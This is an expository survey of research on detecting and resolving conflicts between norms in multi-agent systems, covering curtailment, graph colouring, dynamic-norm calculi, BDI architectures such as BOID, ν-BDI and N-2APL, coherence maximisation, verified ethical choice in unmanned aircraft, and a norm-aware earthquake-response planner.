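ban:    forbidden    share(Info, ag1)
duty:   obligatory   share(info1, X)
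```

Names that start with a capital letter are variables, so Info can be any information and X any agent. Names that start with a lowercase letter stand for one particular item or agent.

The program compares the two actions by unification, a standard operation in automated theorem proving that looks for values of the variables that make two expressions identical. In the first position, Info and info1 match if Info = info1, and in the second, ag1 and X match if X = ag1. Both expressions then become share(info1, ag1), the one action that the ban forbids and the duty requires. If the duty had been to share info1 with ag2 only, unification would have failed because ag1 and ag2 are different agents, and there would have been no conflict.

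Unification alone isn't enough to detect a conflict when the norms also restrict their variables. In another example, an agent must place a sensor on a grid at a position with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 5 to 45. A second norm forbids placing it where X is from 5 to 60 and Y is from 15 to 40. A constraint solver finds that positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 15 to 40 fall under both norms. If the forbidden area began at X = 55, the actions would still unify, but no position would fall under both norms, so they wouldn't conflict.

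The program reports a conflict if all of these conditions hold:

- one norm is a prohibition and the other is an obligation or a permission;
- their agents, roles and actions unify;
- some values satisfy the constraints of both norms;
- the periods in which the norms are active overlap.

Designers can also tell the program that one action counts as another, for example that forwarding a message counts as sharing it. A duty to forward then conflicts with a ban on sharing, even though the two norms use different words. The same mechanism tracks a norm when one agent delegates a task to another.

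### Narrowing one of the norms

Kollingbaum and colleagues resolve a conflict by curtailment, which adds a constraint to one norm so that it no longer covers the cases the two norms share. The added constraint is always the negation of a constraint in the other norm. The program first moves all specific names into constraints, so the ban becomes share(Info, Y) with Y = ag1, and the duty becomes share(I, X) with I = info1. To narrow the ban, the program negates the duty's constraint and adds the result in the ban's own variables, as Info ≠ info1. To narrow the duty, it negates the ban's constraint and adds X ≠ ag1.

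| Norm that gives way | Added constraint | The ban afterwards | The duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Info ≠ info1 | Share nothing with ag1 except info1 | Share info1 with everyone |
| Duty | X ≠ ag1 | Share nothing with ag1 | Share info1 with everyone except ag1 |

A norm can split into several pieces when the norm it conflicts with has several constraints. If the program narrows the sensor ban, it tries the opposite of each limit in the obligation: X below 10, X above 50, Y below 5 and Y above 45. It discards the last two as impossible because the ban only applied to Y from 15 to 40. That leaves two smaller bans, one where X is at least 5 but below 10 and one where X is above 50 but no more than 60. The program keeps both to preserve as much of the original ban as it can.

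The sensor example also shows a limitation that Kollingbaum and colleagues acknowledge. Their program treats an obligation as covering every value its variables can take, whereas people usually mean that the agent should do the thing once, with any suitable value. On the usual reading, the agent can satisfy both norms without narrowing either by putting the sensor at X = 20, Y = 10, which is inside the required area and outside the forbidden one. The duty to share info1, however, does cover every agent, including ag1.

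If someone later withdraws the duty, the ban should regain its full scope, so the program keeps a history of the whole set of norms. To remove a norm, it returns to the state before that norm was added and then re-adds the later norms one by one. Kollingbaum and colleagues published a prototype of the curtailment step as a short logic program but reported no experiments, so they give no evidence of how well this works with thousands of norms.

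### Who decides which norm gives way

The program follows policies agreed on in advance, so the agents don't choose which norm to narrow. Each policy specifies a kind of norm to narrow, a kind to preserve, and the condition under which the policy applies. One sample policy narrows any prohibition that is older than the permission it conflicts with. In an earlier version of the method, prohibitions always gave way, to keep the agents' choices as open as possible. The published algorithm has no step for a conflict that no policy covers, so whoever writes the policies has to anticipate every kind of conflicting pair.

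Most policies come from the three legal maxims mentioned earlier: *lex posterior* favours the later norm, *lex specialis* the more specific one, and *lex superior* the one from the higher authority.

Only *lex posterior* resolves the conflict between the ban and the duty. The duty prevails because it is later. Neither norm is more specific, because the ban singles out a recipient and the duty singles out an item. Authority can't settle the conflict either, because the example leaves out who issued the norms. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* illustrates a different case with a pair of table manners from the philosopher John Horty. One rule forbids eating with your fingers, and the other requires it if you are served asparagus. Only *lex specialis* helps here, because the asparagus rule is more specific.

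The maxims can also conflict. In an example from Olson and colleagues, someone first orders you to help cook vegetables on Monday and later bans cooking vegetables in the morning. On Monday morning, *lex specialis* favours helping, because helping to cook vegetables is a particular way of cooking them, while *lex posterior* favours the ban. Olson and colleagues follow the later statement because they think a speaker who issues a general ban after a specific order is taking the order back. If the ban came first, the speaker would only be adding an exception to it.

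Authority doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. If a head chef gave the order to help and an assistant later announced the ban, two maxims would favour helping and one would favour the ban. The designer would have to decide whether to follow the majority.

### Conflicts that a comparison of two norms misses

*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, classifies 28 papers on detecting conflicts. Fifteen of the methods check the norms before the system runs, and 13 while it is running. Eighteen can find indirect conflicts, in which the norms concern different but related actions. Besides unification and constraint solving, researchers have translated norms into a common format to compare them, searched records of what agents did, inspected agents' plans, and used model checking, which explores the states a system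 can reach.

The survey also separates clashes between a ban and a duty from clashes between a ban and a permission. Kollingbaum and colleagues treat the two kinds alike. When a ban clashes with a permission, the agent can always comply by not using the permission, so a program that narrows either norm changes the rules for an agent that could already follow them.

Two obligations can also conflict, but the conflict test described above doesn't detect this because it requires one of the norms to be a prohibition. In an example from *Policy-Adaptable Methods*, a shop worker called Andy must answer the phone immediately when a customer calls, and must attend to customers at the cash register between 10:00 and 11:00. Nothing forbids either action, but he can't do both when the phone rings at 10:30.

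A more serious gap is that every detection method in the survey compares only two norms at a time. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, describe a rescue in which this matters. The commander of team A must evacuate stranded aid workers, the team may not share intelligence from its drones, and helicopters may not fly in bad weather. In good weather, the team can fly its own helicopters and comply with all three norms. In bad weather, the only alternative to flying is to ask team B for help, which requires sharing the intelligence.

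Any two of these norms are compatible, but all three together conflict, just as the robot had enough battery for any two of its three errands but not for all of them. The team could carry out the evacuation if it were allowed to share intelligence or fly in bad weather. A program that compares norms in pairs finds no conflict until someone adds a duty to share the intelligence or specifies that evacuating the workers now involves sharing it.

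Whether rules conflict can also depend on the order of events. Belchior, Santos and Silva describe two ways to look for such conflicts during design. In one, the designer supplies possible sequences of events and a program checks each for conflicts. In the other, the program finds potential conflicts and produces the sequences that would lead to them.

### Choosing a set of norms to keep

While curtailment deals with conflicts as they come up, *Policy-Adaptable Methods*, a master's dissertation that Johnny Joyce wrote in 2020 and that appeared online in 2025, considers them all together. Joyce draws each norm as a point and joins two points with a line if the norms conflict. A program then colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour. An agent can safely adopt all the norms of any one colour, because none of them conflict with each other.

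The program scores each colour by how often its norms take precedence over norms they conflict with, according to whichever maxim the designer prefers. It keeps the norms of the colour with the highest score and drops the rest. An improved version then adds any other norm that doesn't conflict with those already chosen.

Andy has six norms, and two pairs of them conflict. His duty to answer the phone conflicts with his duty at the register, and a ban on disclosing confidential information conflicts with a duty to tell a partner company about a joint project. If the program breaks ties in numerical order, Joyce's colouring procedure gives one colour to the disclosure ban and the phone duty, and the other colour to the duty to tell the partner and the register duty.

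This grouping can make the program settle two unrelated conflicts together, because it assigns the colours before it takes anyone's preferences into account. Suppose Andy's employer ranks sharing with the partner above confidentiality, and the phone above the register. Each colour then contains one norm she ranked higher and one she ranked lower, so the two scores are equal. Whichever colour the program picks, Andy keeps one of the lower-ranked norms and drops one of the higher-ranked ones.

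Joyce relates the method to argumentation theory, the study of which arguments a person can reasonably accept when some attack others. A set of arguments is admissible if none of its members attack each other and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks it. He treats each norm as an argument and each conflict as an attack in both directions, and proves that the chosen norms always form an admissible set. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, when every attack goes both ways, any set of norms without internal conflicts automatically attacks its attackers, so even a set of trivial norms would be admissible.

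The most elaborate versions curtail norms instead of dropping them. The program goes through the colours from best to worst and admits every norm, but narrows each new one wherever it conflicts with a norm already admitted. Andy would then follow the weaker norm in each pair whenever the stronger one didn't apply or he couldn't follow it.

Joyce tested the versions that drop norms on random networks of 16 norms with between 1 and 240 conflicts, counting each conflict once in each direction. He ran ten trials for each number of conflicts and compared the number of norms the program kept with results that Oren and colleagues published in 2008. Choosing the largest colour kept about as many norms as one of the earlier methods, more than dropping norms at random, and fewer than the best of the earlier methods. The comparison is approximate because Joyce made it by laying his graphs over an image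 of theirs.

He also measured how often the norms the program kept outranked the ones they displaced. To his surprise, keeping additional norms after choosing a colour didn't improve this score. He left the curtailment versions for future work because they keep every norm in some form, so counting norms is no use. The norms in these tests were numbers with randomly chosen conflicts, so the results don't show whether an agent would behave better. His formula for *lex posterior* is also reversed, so it favours the earlier norm, but this didn't affect the tests because they used an arbitrary ranking.

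### Norms that change while an agent is running

Olson and colleagues object to rewriting norms because a long chain of edits is difficult to maintain. Their 2024 calculus instead keeps every statement as the speaker made it and records when she made it. It then uses default rules, which hold unless something contradicts them, to infer what she currently wants. Suppose she forbids you to cook vegetables on Monday and later orders you to help cook them in the morning. The calculus infers that you must help with the vegetables on Monday morning. You still must not cook peppers, because her later statement was only about helping.

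Olson and colleagues also call *lex specialis* a red herring. In some of their cases the more specific norm wins whichever came first, but those norms don't really conflict, as with the duty to cook and the optional help described earlier. When two norms do contradict each other, the later one wins, so specificity never decides anything by itself. They support this with proofs and no experiments. The proofs show that the calculus applies its rules consistently, but they can't show that later statements should win, because the rules already assume it.

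*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) applies similar ideas to an agent that has to act. In its example, a woman called Karli tells the agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and when she has children, she requires it to share her health conditions with them. The new rules resemble those of the 2024 calculus but use a more expressive logic, which can describe relationships such as "Karli's husband". They also allow stronger conclusions from permissions than the theory behind the earlier calculus would support.

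The agent also needs a default for actions that nobody has mentioned. Olson and colleagues suggest assuming that the person objects to sensitive actions, such as sharing personal data, but not to harmless ones, such as walking or sitting.

When the agent assumes that she objects, it acts only if she has given a permission that still stands. A prohibition can cancel a permission in two ways:

- A later prohibition cancels it if it covers everything the permission covers. If Karli tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later says "Do not share my medical records", the children lose access.
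- An earlier or later prohibition that covers only part of what she permitted cancels that part. If Karli allows the agent to share her medical records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the ban holds in either order.

Under these rules, the agent with info1 would not send it to ag1. The ban applies only to ag1, while the duty covers every agent, so the ban prevails even though the duty came later. A curtailment policy based on *lex posterior*, which favors the later rule, would instead require the agent to send info1 to ag1.

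Olson and colleagues also simplify the problem by using norms only to rule out actions, never to prompt them. Before the agent carries out a plan, it checks that the person concerned would allow it. An obligation counts only as a permission, so Karli's order to share her health conditions with her children means that the agent may do so, not that it must. Contradictory rules never leave the agent stuck, because doing nothing is always acceptable. This is a sensible precaution for private data, but it wouldn't help the commander who has to evacuate the aid workers.

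The researchers tested the approach in SocialBot, a program that learns people's preferences and privacy rules through conversation. If someone asks what Karli likes, SocialBot looks up the answer and checks whether she would allow that person to know. If she wouldn't, it replies that it can't say. The researchers created 1,536 short dialogues covering the possible types of conflict and wrote the correct reply for each by hand. SocialBot gave the correct reply in every dialogue.

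In one of the dialogues, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, then adds "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and, later, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the researchers count "I can't say" as the correct reply. This pair of norms has the same structure as the ban on ag1 and the duty to share info1. Some people would take Plato's later statement to mean that Socrates may now hear about the juice. SocialBot's perfect score, which the researchers compare only with random guessing among five replies, shows that it applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules match what people mean. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogues were synthetic and involved only one kind of action, and they are collecting conversations with real users.

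### Does narrowing a norm change what its author meant?

Whoever banned sharing with ag1 meant the ban to cover any information. Curtailment adds an exception for info1 that the ban's author never made and may not know about. One could object that the agent now follows a different rule and only appears to comply with the original.

Curtailment narrows a norm only where it conflicts with another, and the agent couldn't follow both there anyway. The history also lets the program restore the original ban if someone withdraws the duty. But the exception can outlast the conflict, because a narrowed norm keeps its own start and end times. If the duty to share info1 expires after five ticks, the ban still exempts info1 until someone formally removes the duty. The ban's author also gets no sign that anything has changed, because an agent that sends info1 to ag1 under the narrowed ban commits no violation.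 If the ban had stayed as it was and carried a penalty, the violation would have been on record.

Olson and colleagues avoid part of the objection in their 2026 paper by separating what people say from what they believe. SocialBot never edits a statement, and its conclusion about what someone wants is only an estimate that a new statement can correct. But it still acts on that estimate. When Karli says "Do not share my medical records", she may be thinking of her employer and have forgotten that her children need to know about her health conditions. The rules still stop SocialBot from sharing the records with her children. A human assistant would probably ask her first, but the rules don't include that step.

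The objection is strongest when the two norms come from different people. If Karli made both statements, the later one is at least evidence of what she wants now. If one person banned sharing with ag1 and someone else ordered everyone to share info1, the order is no evidence of why the ban was imposed. The person who imposed the ban may have known that ag1 leaks information. Narrowing the ban then overrules that person, and the program needs some reason to put one person's wishes above another's. Neither of the two approaches by Olson and colleagues covers this, because both deal with one person's norms at a time. Vasconcelos and colleagues include a formal account of authority, but someone still has to decide who outranks whom. In their rescue scenario, the evacuation has the highest priority, which is a reason to narrow the ban on sharing intelligence, but the ban on ag1 and the duty to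 share info1 have no such ranking.

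## Agents whose desires, intentions and obligations clash

An agent can face conflicts even when its norms are consistent, because it also has its own goals and tasks it has already started. Suppose a program manages the schedule of a researcher who has agreed to review a paper by Friday, and on Thursday a relative falls ill. The program has to decide whether she misses the deadline, and a method that narrows or drops conflicting norms would not help, because no rule contradicts another.

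Researchers often write such programs as BDI agents, which work with beliefs (the agent's stored statements about the world), desires (states it might try to bring about) and intentions (plans it has committed to). The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Someone who intends to catch a plane doesn't keep weighing whether to take a nap instead, which makes her behaviour more stable and saves her a lot of deliberation.

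### The decision cycle

A BDI agent repeats a short loop, which Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), describe roughly as follows:

1. The agent takes in new events and updates its beliefs.
2. It looks in its library for plans whose trigger matches an event.
3. It keeps the plans whose conditions hold according to its beliefs.
4. It chooses one of these and adds it to its intentions.
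5. It carries out one step of an intention and starts again.

The programmer writes the plans in advance, so the agent mostly selects plans, whereas the rover's planner had to construct them.

A clash can arise when the agent generates its goals. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) describes a component that merges beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires into goals, and these inputs may support conflicting goals. A clash can also arise at step 4, if every available plan for an acceptable goal breaks some norm, or at step 5, if a new obligation arrives while the agent is halfway through something else.

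### BOID: the order of the rules settles the conflict

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) deals with the clash at the level of goals. It adds obligations to the usual beliefs, desires and intentions, and represents all four attitudes as rules of the form "if a, then w". It lists fifteen kinds of conflict. Four are within a single attitude, such as when a duty to be honest conflicts with a duty to be polite, and eleven are between two or more attitudes.

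The agent starts with a set of observations, which no rule can override. The rules work like Reiter's default rules, so a rule can't apply if the set contradicts its conclusion. The agent takes the applicable rule with the highest priority, adds its conclusion to the set, and repeats this until no rule can add anything new. Broersen and colleagues call the finished set an extension, and a planner then works out how to achieve what it contains.

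One of their examples concerns a smoker whose office is in a non-smoking area. With an extra duty to open the window, it looks like this:

```
observation:  in office
belief:       in office         ->  non-smoking area
obligation:   non-smoking area  ->  not smoke
obligation:   smoke             ->  open window
desire:       in office         ->  smoke
```

A social agent applies obligations before desires, and a selfish agent does the opposite.

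| | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | in office | in office |
| Belief rule | adds "non-smoking area" | adds "non-smoking area" |
| Next rule | obligation adds "not smoke" | desire adds "smoke" |
| Then | the desire to smoke is blocked | the ban is blocked, and the other obligation adds "open window" |
| Outcome | doesn't smoke | smokes with the window open |

The two agents have the same rules and differ only in the order in which they apply them. The duty to open the window is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the selfish agent complies with it because "smoke" is already in its set when it gets to the obligations.

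After each new conclusion, the agent returns to its belief rules to account for the consequences of its choice. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, an agent that desires to go to the dentist comes to believe that the visit will hurt, but does not come to desire the pain.

Beliefs always come first in the agents they consider, which leaves six possible orders for desires, intentions and obligations. An agent that put desires before beliefs would be a wishful thinker. In their example, it would conclude that it will take a long vacation and also that it can't get the time off.

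An agent that ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires, counts as social because its obligations outrank its desires. But if it decided yesterday to go to the cinema and today acquires a duty to visit its mother, it still goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. A desire that has become an intention therefore overrides an obligation that would have outranked it a day earlier. Ranking obligations above intentions avoids this, but then any new obligation can interrupt work in progress.

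Ranking the four attitudes doesn't settle conflicts within one of them. Broersen and colleagues discuss a case from earlier work by Dignum and others, in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and can't do both. He must also tell Bob if he won't do Bob's task. If the two tasks have equal priority, the agent builds two extensions, one in which Al helps Bob and one in which he helps Chris and tells Bob. It builds both completely before choosing, because the duty to tell Bob appears only in the second and might affect the choice. For instance, Bob's task might be trivial, while failing to warn him would ruin Al's reputation.

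Broersen and colleagues leave open how the agent should choose between the extensions. They list some options, including choosing at random and choosing the extension that satisfies the most desires, and say that all have drawbacks.

The evidence for BOID consists of worked examples and a prototype written in Prolog. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, few practical systems have used it, partly because it lacks robust implementations and partly because designers struggle to foresee how a large set of rules will interact. The smoking example has four rules and is easy to follow, but with four hundred rules, one early conclusion could block or trigger dozens of others.

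### Ranking plans by the norms they break

Meneguzzi and colleagues' ν-BDI agent keeps the ordinary BDI loop and mainly changes how it chooses a plan. In their example, area 1 is flooding. The available plan is to seal it off, evacuate everyone to another area, and send in an emergency crew from a third area. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the crew to come from nearby, here area 2, 3 or 4.

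When the agent chooses a plan, area 2 is still safe. Sealing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, and the ban on evacuating people there takes effect only then. An agent that checked its options only against the norms currently in force would miss this ban. So ν-BDI simulates each option step by step, updates its beliefs and the active norms after every action, and marks which norms the option has fulfilled or violated.

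| Option | People go to | Crew comes from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send a nearby crew | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | area 2 | area 3 | broken | met | 0 |
| 2 | area 2 | area 4 | broken | met | 0 |
| 3 | area 2 | area 5 | broken | broken | −2 |
| 4 | area 3 | area 4 | met | met | 2 |
| 5 | area 3 | area 5 | met | broken | 0 |
| 6 | area 4 | area 5 | met | broken | 0 |

The score is the number of norms met minus the number broken, so the agent picks option 4. The general formula is

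utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × w₁) − (norms violated × w₂),

where the base utility is what the goal is worth when the agent achieves it with that plan. The table sets the base utility to 0 and both weights to 1.

*Nu-BDI*, an earlier version of the design that Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2012, annotated plans with the norms they would violate and used the annotations to limit which plans the agent could adopt. The agent could violate norms, a few at a time, when it couldn't otherwise achieve its goal. With the later formula, the agent may break a norm even when a compliant plan exists. For example, if evacuating to area 2 were worth 3 more than evacuating to area 3, perhaps because area 2 is closer, option 1 would score 3 and beat option 4.

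The formula also counts all violations equally. If option 4 weren't available, options 1 and 5 would tie at 0, although one moves people into danger and the other only brings the crew from slightly too far away. Giving each norm its own weight would fix this. Meneguzzi and colleagues present their formula as a simplification.

They also describe a strict setting, in which the base utility and the reward for fulfilling norms are both zero. Any plan with a negative score then breaks a norm, and the agent can discard it at the first violation, which makes every norm a hard constraint.

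In the simulation, actions always succeed and have only their intended effects. That is a strong assumption in a flood, where the crew might find the road from area 4 under water. Meneguzzi and colleagues tested the agent on a hypothetical evacuation and judged the overhead of checking norms to be reasonable.

### Deadlines and sanctions

In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) deal with agents that have too little time to do everything they want and ought to do. Their programming language, N-2APL, gives each goal a deadline and each plan a known duration. An obligation becomes a goal whose priority depends on how much the agent wants to avoid the sanction for missing it. A prohibition's priority depends on its sanction in the same way.

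The programmer ranks all the goals and sanctions together. The agent considers its plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It adds a plan to its schedule if every plan chosen so far can still meet its deadline and the new one violates no higher-priority prohibition. It recomputes the schedule when a new goal arrives, so it may drop a review it has already started.

Their running example is a researcher who reviews papers. Suppose a family emergency will take her next four hours and all her reviews are due in eight hours. A review for a major conference takes four hours, and two workshop reviews take two hours each. She can't work on two things at once. If the emergency ranks highest and the conference second, the agent schedules those two and accepts the sanctions for missing both workshop reviews. Adding five more workshops wouldn't change this, because the agent compares priorities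 in lexicographic order.

If the three reviews have equal priority, the agent may still choose the long one just because it considered that one first. The two short reviews would fit in the same four hours and leave one sanction instead of two. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with a similar example and accept it to save computing time. Finding the best schedule is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it quickly in all cases. They prove that their procedure takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of plans. They also prove that it drops a feasible plan only if the plan is incompatible with others of equal or higher priority, or violates a prohibition that ranks at least as high.

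N-2APL takes the terms "social" and "selfish" from BOID but allows a finer ranking. A BOID agent with one order for the four attitudes has to rank all obligations above all desires or vice versa. An N-2APL agent can, for example, rank a family emergency above a review and the review above a game of tennis.

The proofs depend on several restrictions, including fixed, known durations and goals that are worthless after their deadlines. The scheduling would become intractable again if prohibitions could have their own deadlines. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues later implemented a framework that connects N-2APL agents to a program that issues norms and imposes sanctions.

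In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues pointed out that neither N-2APL nor ν-BDI can add a step to a plan to comply with a norm. Their example is a commuter who risks a fine by using public transport without a ticket. They turn the norm into a small, separate goal, with one plan for complying with it (buy a ticket) and another for violating it (do nothing). Just before going to the station, the agent suspends its journey, chooses between these plans, and then continues.

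The ticket has a cost of 1 and the risk of a fine has a cost of 1.5. An agent that values public services halves the ticket's cost and buys one, while an agent that resents paying for them doubles it and travels without a ticket. Preferences don't have to be numbers, and they may leave some options unranked. The approach works with existing BDI languages, although Winikoff and colleagues have tried it only on small variations of this example.

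### Choosing the norms that fit together best

In *A coherence maximisation process for solving normative inconsistencies*, Criado, Black and Luck (2016) object to preference orders over norms that a designer fixes in advance. Such an order compares norms in pairs, and it isn't clear how an agent should use it to select from a larger set with several inconsistencies. They add that in a changing environment it may be impossible to find one order that works in every situation. Their agent instead uses its current beliefs and goals to work out which whole sets of norms it prefers.

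The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence. Some items support each other and others conflict, and each link has a weight. The agent divides the items into those it accepts and those it rejects. A supporting link counts if both items are on the same side, and a conflicting link counts if they are on opposite sides. The agent looks for the division in which the links that count have the highest total weight.

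A simplified example can use the ban on sharing information with agent ag1 and the duty to share info1 with everyone. Suppose the conflict between them has a weight of 3. The agent believes that ag1 leaks information, which supports the ban with a weight of 2, and that ag1 urgently needs info1, which supports the duty with a weight of 1. If the agent accepts both beliefs, the totals are:

| Accepted norms | Conflict | Support for the ban | Support for the duty | Total |
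|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Duty only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent follows the ban. If it then learns that ag1 has fixed the leak, the ban loses its support and the totals for the first two rows become 3 and 4. The agent then follows the duty instead, without anyone changing a priority. An N-2APL agent would continue to avoid whichever sanction its programmer had ranked higher, because the ranking stays the same while the agent runs.

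This approach takes account of why a norm exists, which neither *lex posterior* nor *lex superior* does. But like a weighted sum, it depends on weights that someone supplies. Finding the best division is also NP-hard in general, so an agent with many norms and beliefs may have to use an approximation. And to predict what the agent will do next week, a user has to know what it will believe by then.

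### An aircraft with no ethical option

In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) instead use a fixed order so that they can prove properties of the result. They consider unmanned aircraft in which a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and ordinary control software does the flying. The designers rank a set of ethical principles and supply rules stating which actions violate which principles in which contexts.

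If the agent has a plan that violates no principle, it uses that plan. Otherwise it compares the violations and picks the least unethical plan. Suppose an aircraft loses power and can reach only a busy road, a field of cattle and a car park full of empty cars. If the agent ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, then damage to property, it chooses the car park. If the principles against all three harms were hard constraints, the agent would have no plan.

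Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to verify that the agent chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. A model checker covers every possible run for the inputs its users allow, whereas testing covers only some of those runs.

That last condition matters because, if the camera misses someone asleep in one of the cars, the aircraft may land on that person and its decision will still satisfy the verified property. The proof also assumes that the designers have labelled the violations correctly and that the list of plans is reasonably complete. The agent can't choose a safe meadow that isn't on the list. The proof does rule out faults in the decision itself, such as a programming error that makes the agent choose the road when it knows about the car park.

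### Is a fixed order too rigid?

Of the designs above, BOID is the easiest to criticise as rigid. A designer who makes the agent social, so that it doesn't smoke in the office, also makes it put a duty to tidy its desk above a desire to see a doctor. N-2APL avoids this by ranking goals and sanctions individually. It can still give up twenty workshop reviews for one conference review, and a reasonable person might decide otherwise. Criado, Black and Luck would add that no designer can foresee every situation in which the order will apply.

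Defenders of fixed orders can point to their practical benefits. Users can tell from a BOID agent's type which attitude will win. Alechina and colleagues need the strict ranking to keep their agent's deliberation fast. In the aircraft case, the designers can state in one sentence what they want to verify.

This reply's point about verification is weaker than it looks, because a model checker doesn't require a fixed order. It can check any precisely specified decision procedure, including the formula in ν-BDI. The approaches differ in what designers can hope to prove. With ranked principles, they can show that the aircraft never knowingly harms a person to save property, however much property is at stake. With a weighted formula, the same guarantee holds only as long as the property is worth less than some limit, and someone has to make sure that it always is. With coherence, whether the guarantee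 holds depends on all the agent's relevant beliefs, and each additional yes-or-no belief can double the number of cases to check.

A fixed order can also be less rigid than the objection implies. The aircraft's ranking of principles stays the same, but the rules about what violates them depend on the context, so the designers can add exceptions. For example, landing on a road could count as endangering people during the day but not when the road is closed. Each exception adds to what the model checker has to explore, and somebody still has to think of it beforehand.

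The case for a fixed order is fairly strong for an aircraft that is losing power, because there is no time to consult anyone, the principles are few, and most people would agree on their ranking. It is weak for the researcher's diary, since the program can ask her, a wrong choice does little harm, and her priorities change from week to week. Even for the aircraft, the proof covers only whether the agent follows its ranking, so it would also succeed if the designers had mistakenly ranked property above people.

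## An earthquake-response planner that weighs goals against rules

Unlike most BDI agents, the agent that Shams and colleagues designed builds its own plans, as the rover's planner does. It subtracts a penalty for each norm a plan breaks. The agent advises earthquake responders, who have given it two goals. Running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, water and medicine. Organising a survivors' camp is worth 18 and requires a secured area and a shelter.

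The agent also has two norms. It must not start building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, or it incurs a penalty of 5. Once it detects poison in the water, it must start shutting off the supply within 2 time units, or it incurs a penalty of 10.

### The formal problem

The planning problem is a tuple P = (FL, Δ, A, G, N), where

- FL is a set of fluents, which are statements that can become true or false over time, such as "the area is evacuated";
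- Δ is the initial state, in which there has been an earthquake, medics are present, people are wounded, the area is populated and the water is on;
- A is a set of durative actions, each with preconditions, effects and a duration;
- G is the set of goals, each with its requirements and its value;
- N is the set of norms.

The agent has seven actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Duration |
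|---|---|---|---|
| Detect shock | none | shock detected | 1 |
| Detect poison | none | poison detected | 1 |
| Stop water | poison detected, water on | water off | 1 |
| Get medicine | earthquake, people wounded | medicine available | 3 |
| Evacuate | shock detected, area populated | area evacuated, no longer populated | 5 |
| Secure area | area evacuated | area secured, access closed | 3 |
| Build shelter | area secured and evacuated, no shock detected | shelter built, area no longer evacuated | 4 |

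An action's preconditions must hold for as long as it runs, and its effects appear only when it ends. The agent can't start two actions at the same moment, but the actions can overlap unless their preconditions or effects contradict each other. For example, the agent can fetch medicine during the evacuation, but it can't build a shelter until the evacuation is over.

### Norms with deadlines

The deadline in each norm counts from the end of the action that triggers the norm. If the agent starts detecting a shock at time 3, it finishes at 4, and the ban on building runs from 4 until just before 7. Every detection creates a new instance of the ban, with its own deadline and penalty.

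Because actions take time, a designer has to decide what counts as doing something before a deadline. Shams and colleagues allow two readings. The first requires the agent only to start the action in time, and the second requires it to finish as well. Their program uses the first. The second suits a duty to block the main road within 5 time units of an earthquake, since the road stays open until the agent has finished blocking it. But the second reading would make the shelter ban useless, because a shelter takes 4 time units to build and the ban lasts only 3, so the agent could never break it.

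### When a goal and a norm conflict

The program generates plans without looking for conflicts, so a conflict shows up only as the absence of a plan that achieves every goal and keeps every norm. Shams and colleagues describe the usual causes. An obligation can conflict with a goal if the required action undoes something the goal needs, as shutting off the water does for the goal of running the hospital. A prohibition can conflict with a goal if the forbidden action would help achieve it, as building a shelter would for the camp.

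Whether the hospital and the water norm conflict depends on the order of events. Suppose the agent starts fetching medicine at time 0 and tests for poison at time 1. The medicine arrives at 3. The agent can wait until 3 to start shutting off the water, which then stays on until 4, so the hospital has everything it needs at time 3. If the agent tests for poison at time 0 instead, it has to start shutting off the water at 1 or 2, and the supply is off by 3. The medicine can't arrive before 4, and no action turns the water back on, so the agent has to choose between the hospital and the norm.

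The agent can satisfy both in the first case only because a goal counts as achieved if its requirements are all met at any single moment. A hospital that runs for one time unit earns the full 25.

The formal version of the norm sets a deadline for shutting off the water and never allows it to be turned back on. In plain English, Shams and colleagues describe the norm as a duty to stop distributing water "for 2 time units", which sounds like a pause. If the norm required only a pause, the hospital could open a little later.

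### Three plans and their totals

The utility of a plan π is

utility(π) = (total value of the goals π achieves) − (total penalty for the norm instances π violates).

The paper's appendix gives three plans for a period of 13 time units:

| Plan | Shocks detected at | Shelter started at | Goal value | Penalties | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hospital only | 0, 1, 2, 11 | never | 25 | 0 | 25 |
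| 2: both goals | 0, 7, 8 | 9 | 25 + 18 | 5 + 5 | 33 |
| 3: both goals | 0 | 9 | 25 + 18 | 0 | 43 |

The camp takes up the whole period, with 1 time unit to detect a shock, 5 to evacuate, 3 to secure the area and 4 to build. In plan 2, the agent detects shocks at 7 and 8, after which the norm bans building until 11 and 12 respectively. The agent starts the shelter at 9, so it breaks the norm twice.

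Plan 3 is the best, and it breaks no rules. The extra detections in plan 2 don't contribute to either goal, so the paper's example never shows a case where breaking a rule is worthwhile. It also shows that the agent can avoid the ban by not checking for shocks. The model treats detection as the agent's choice, although aftershocks happen whether or not anyone checks for them.

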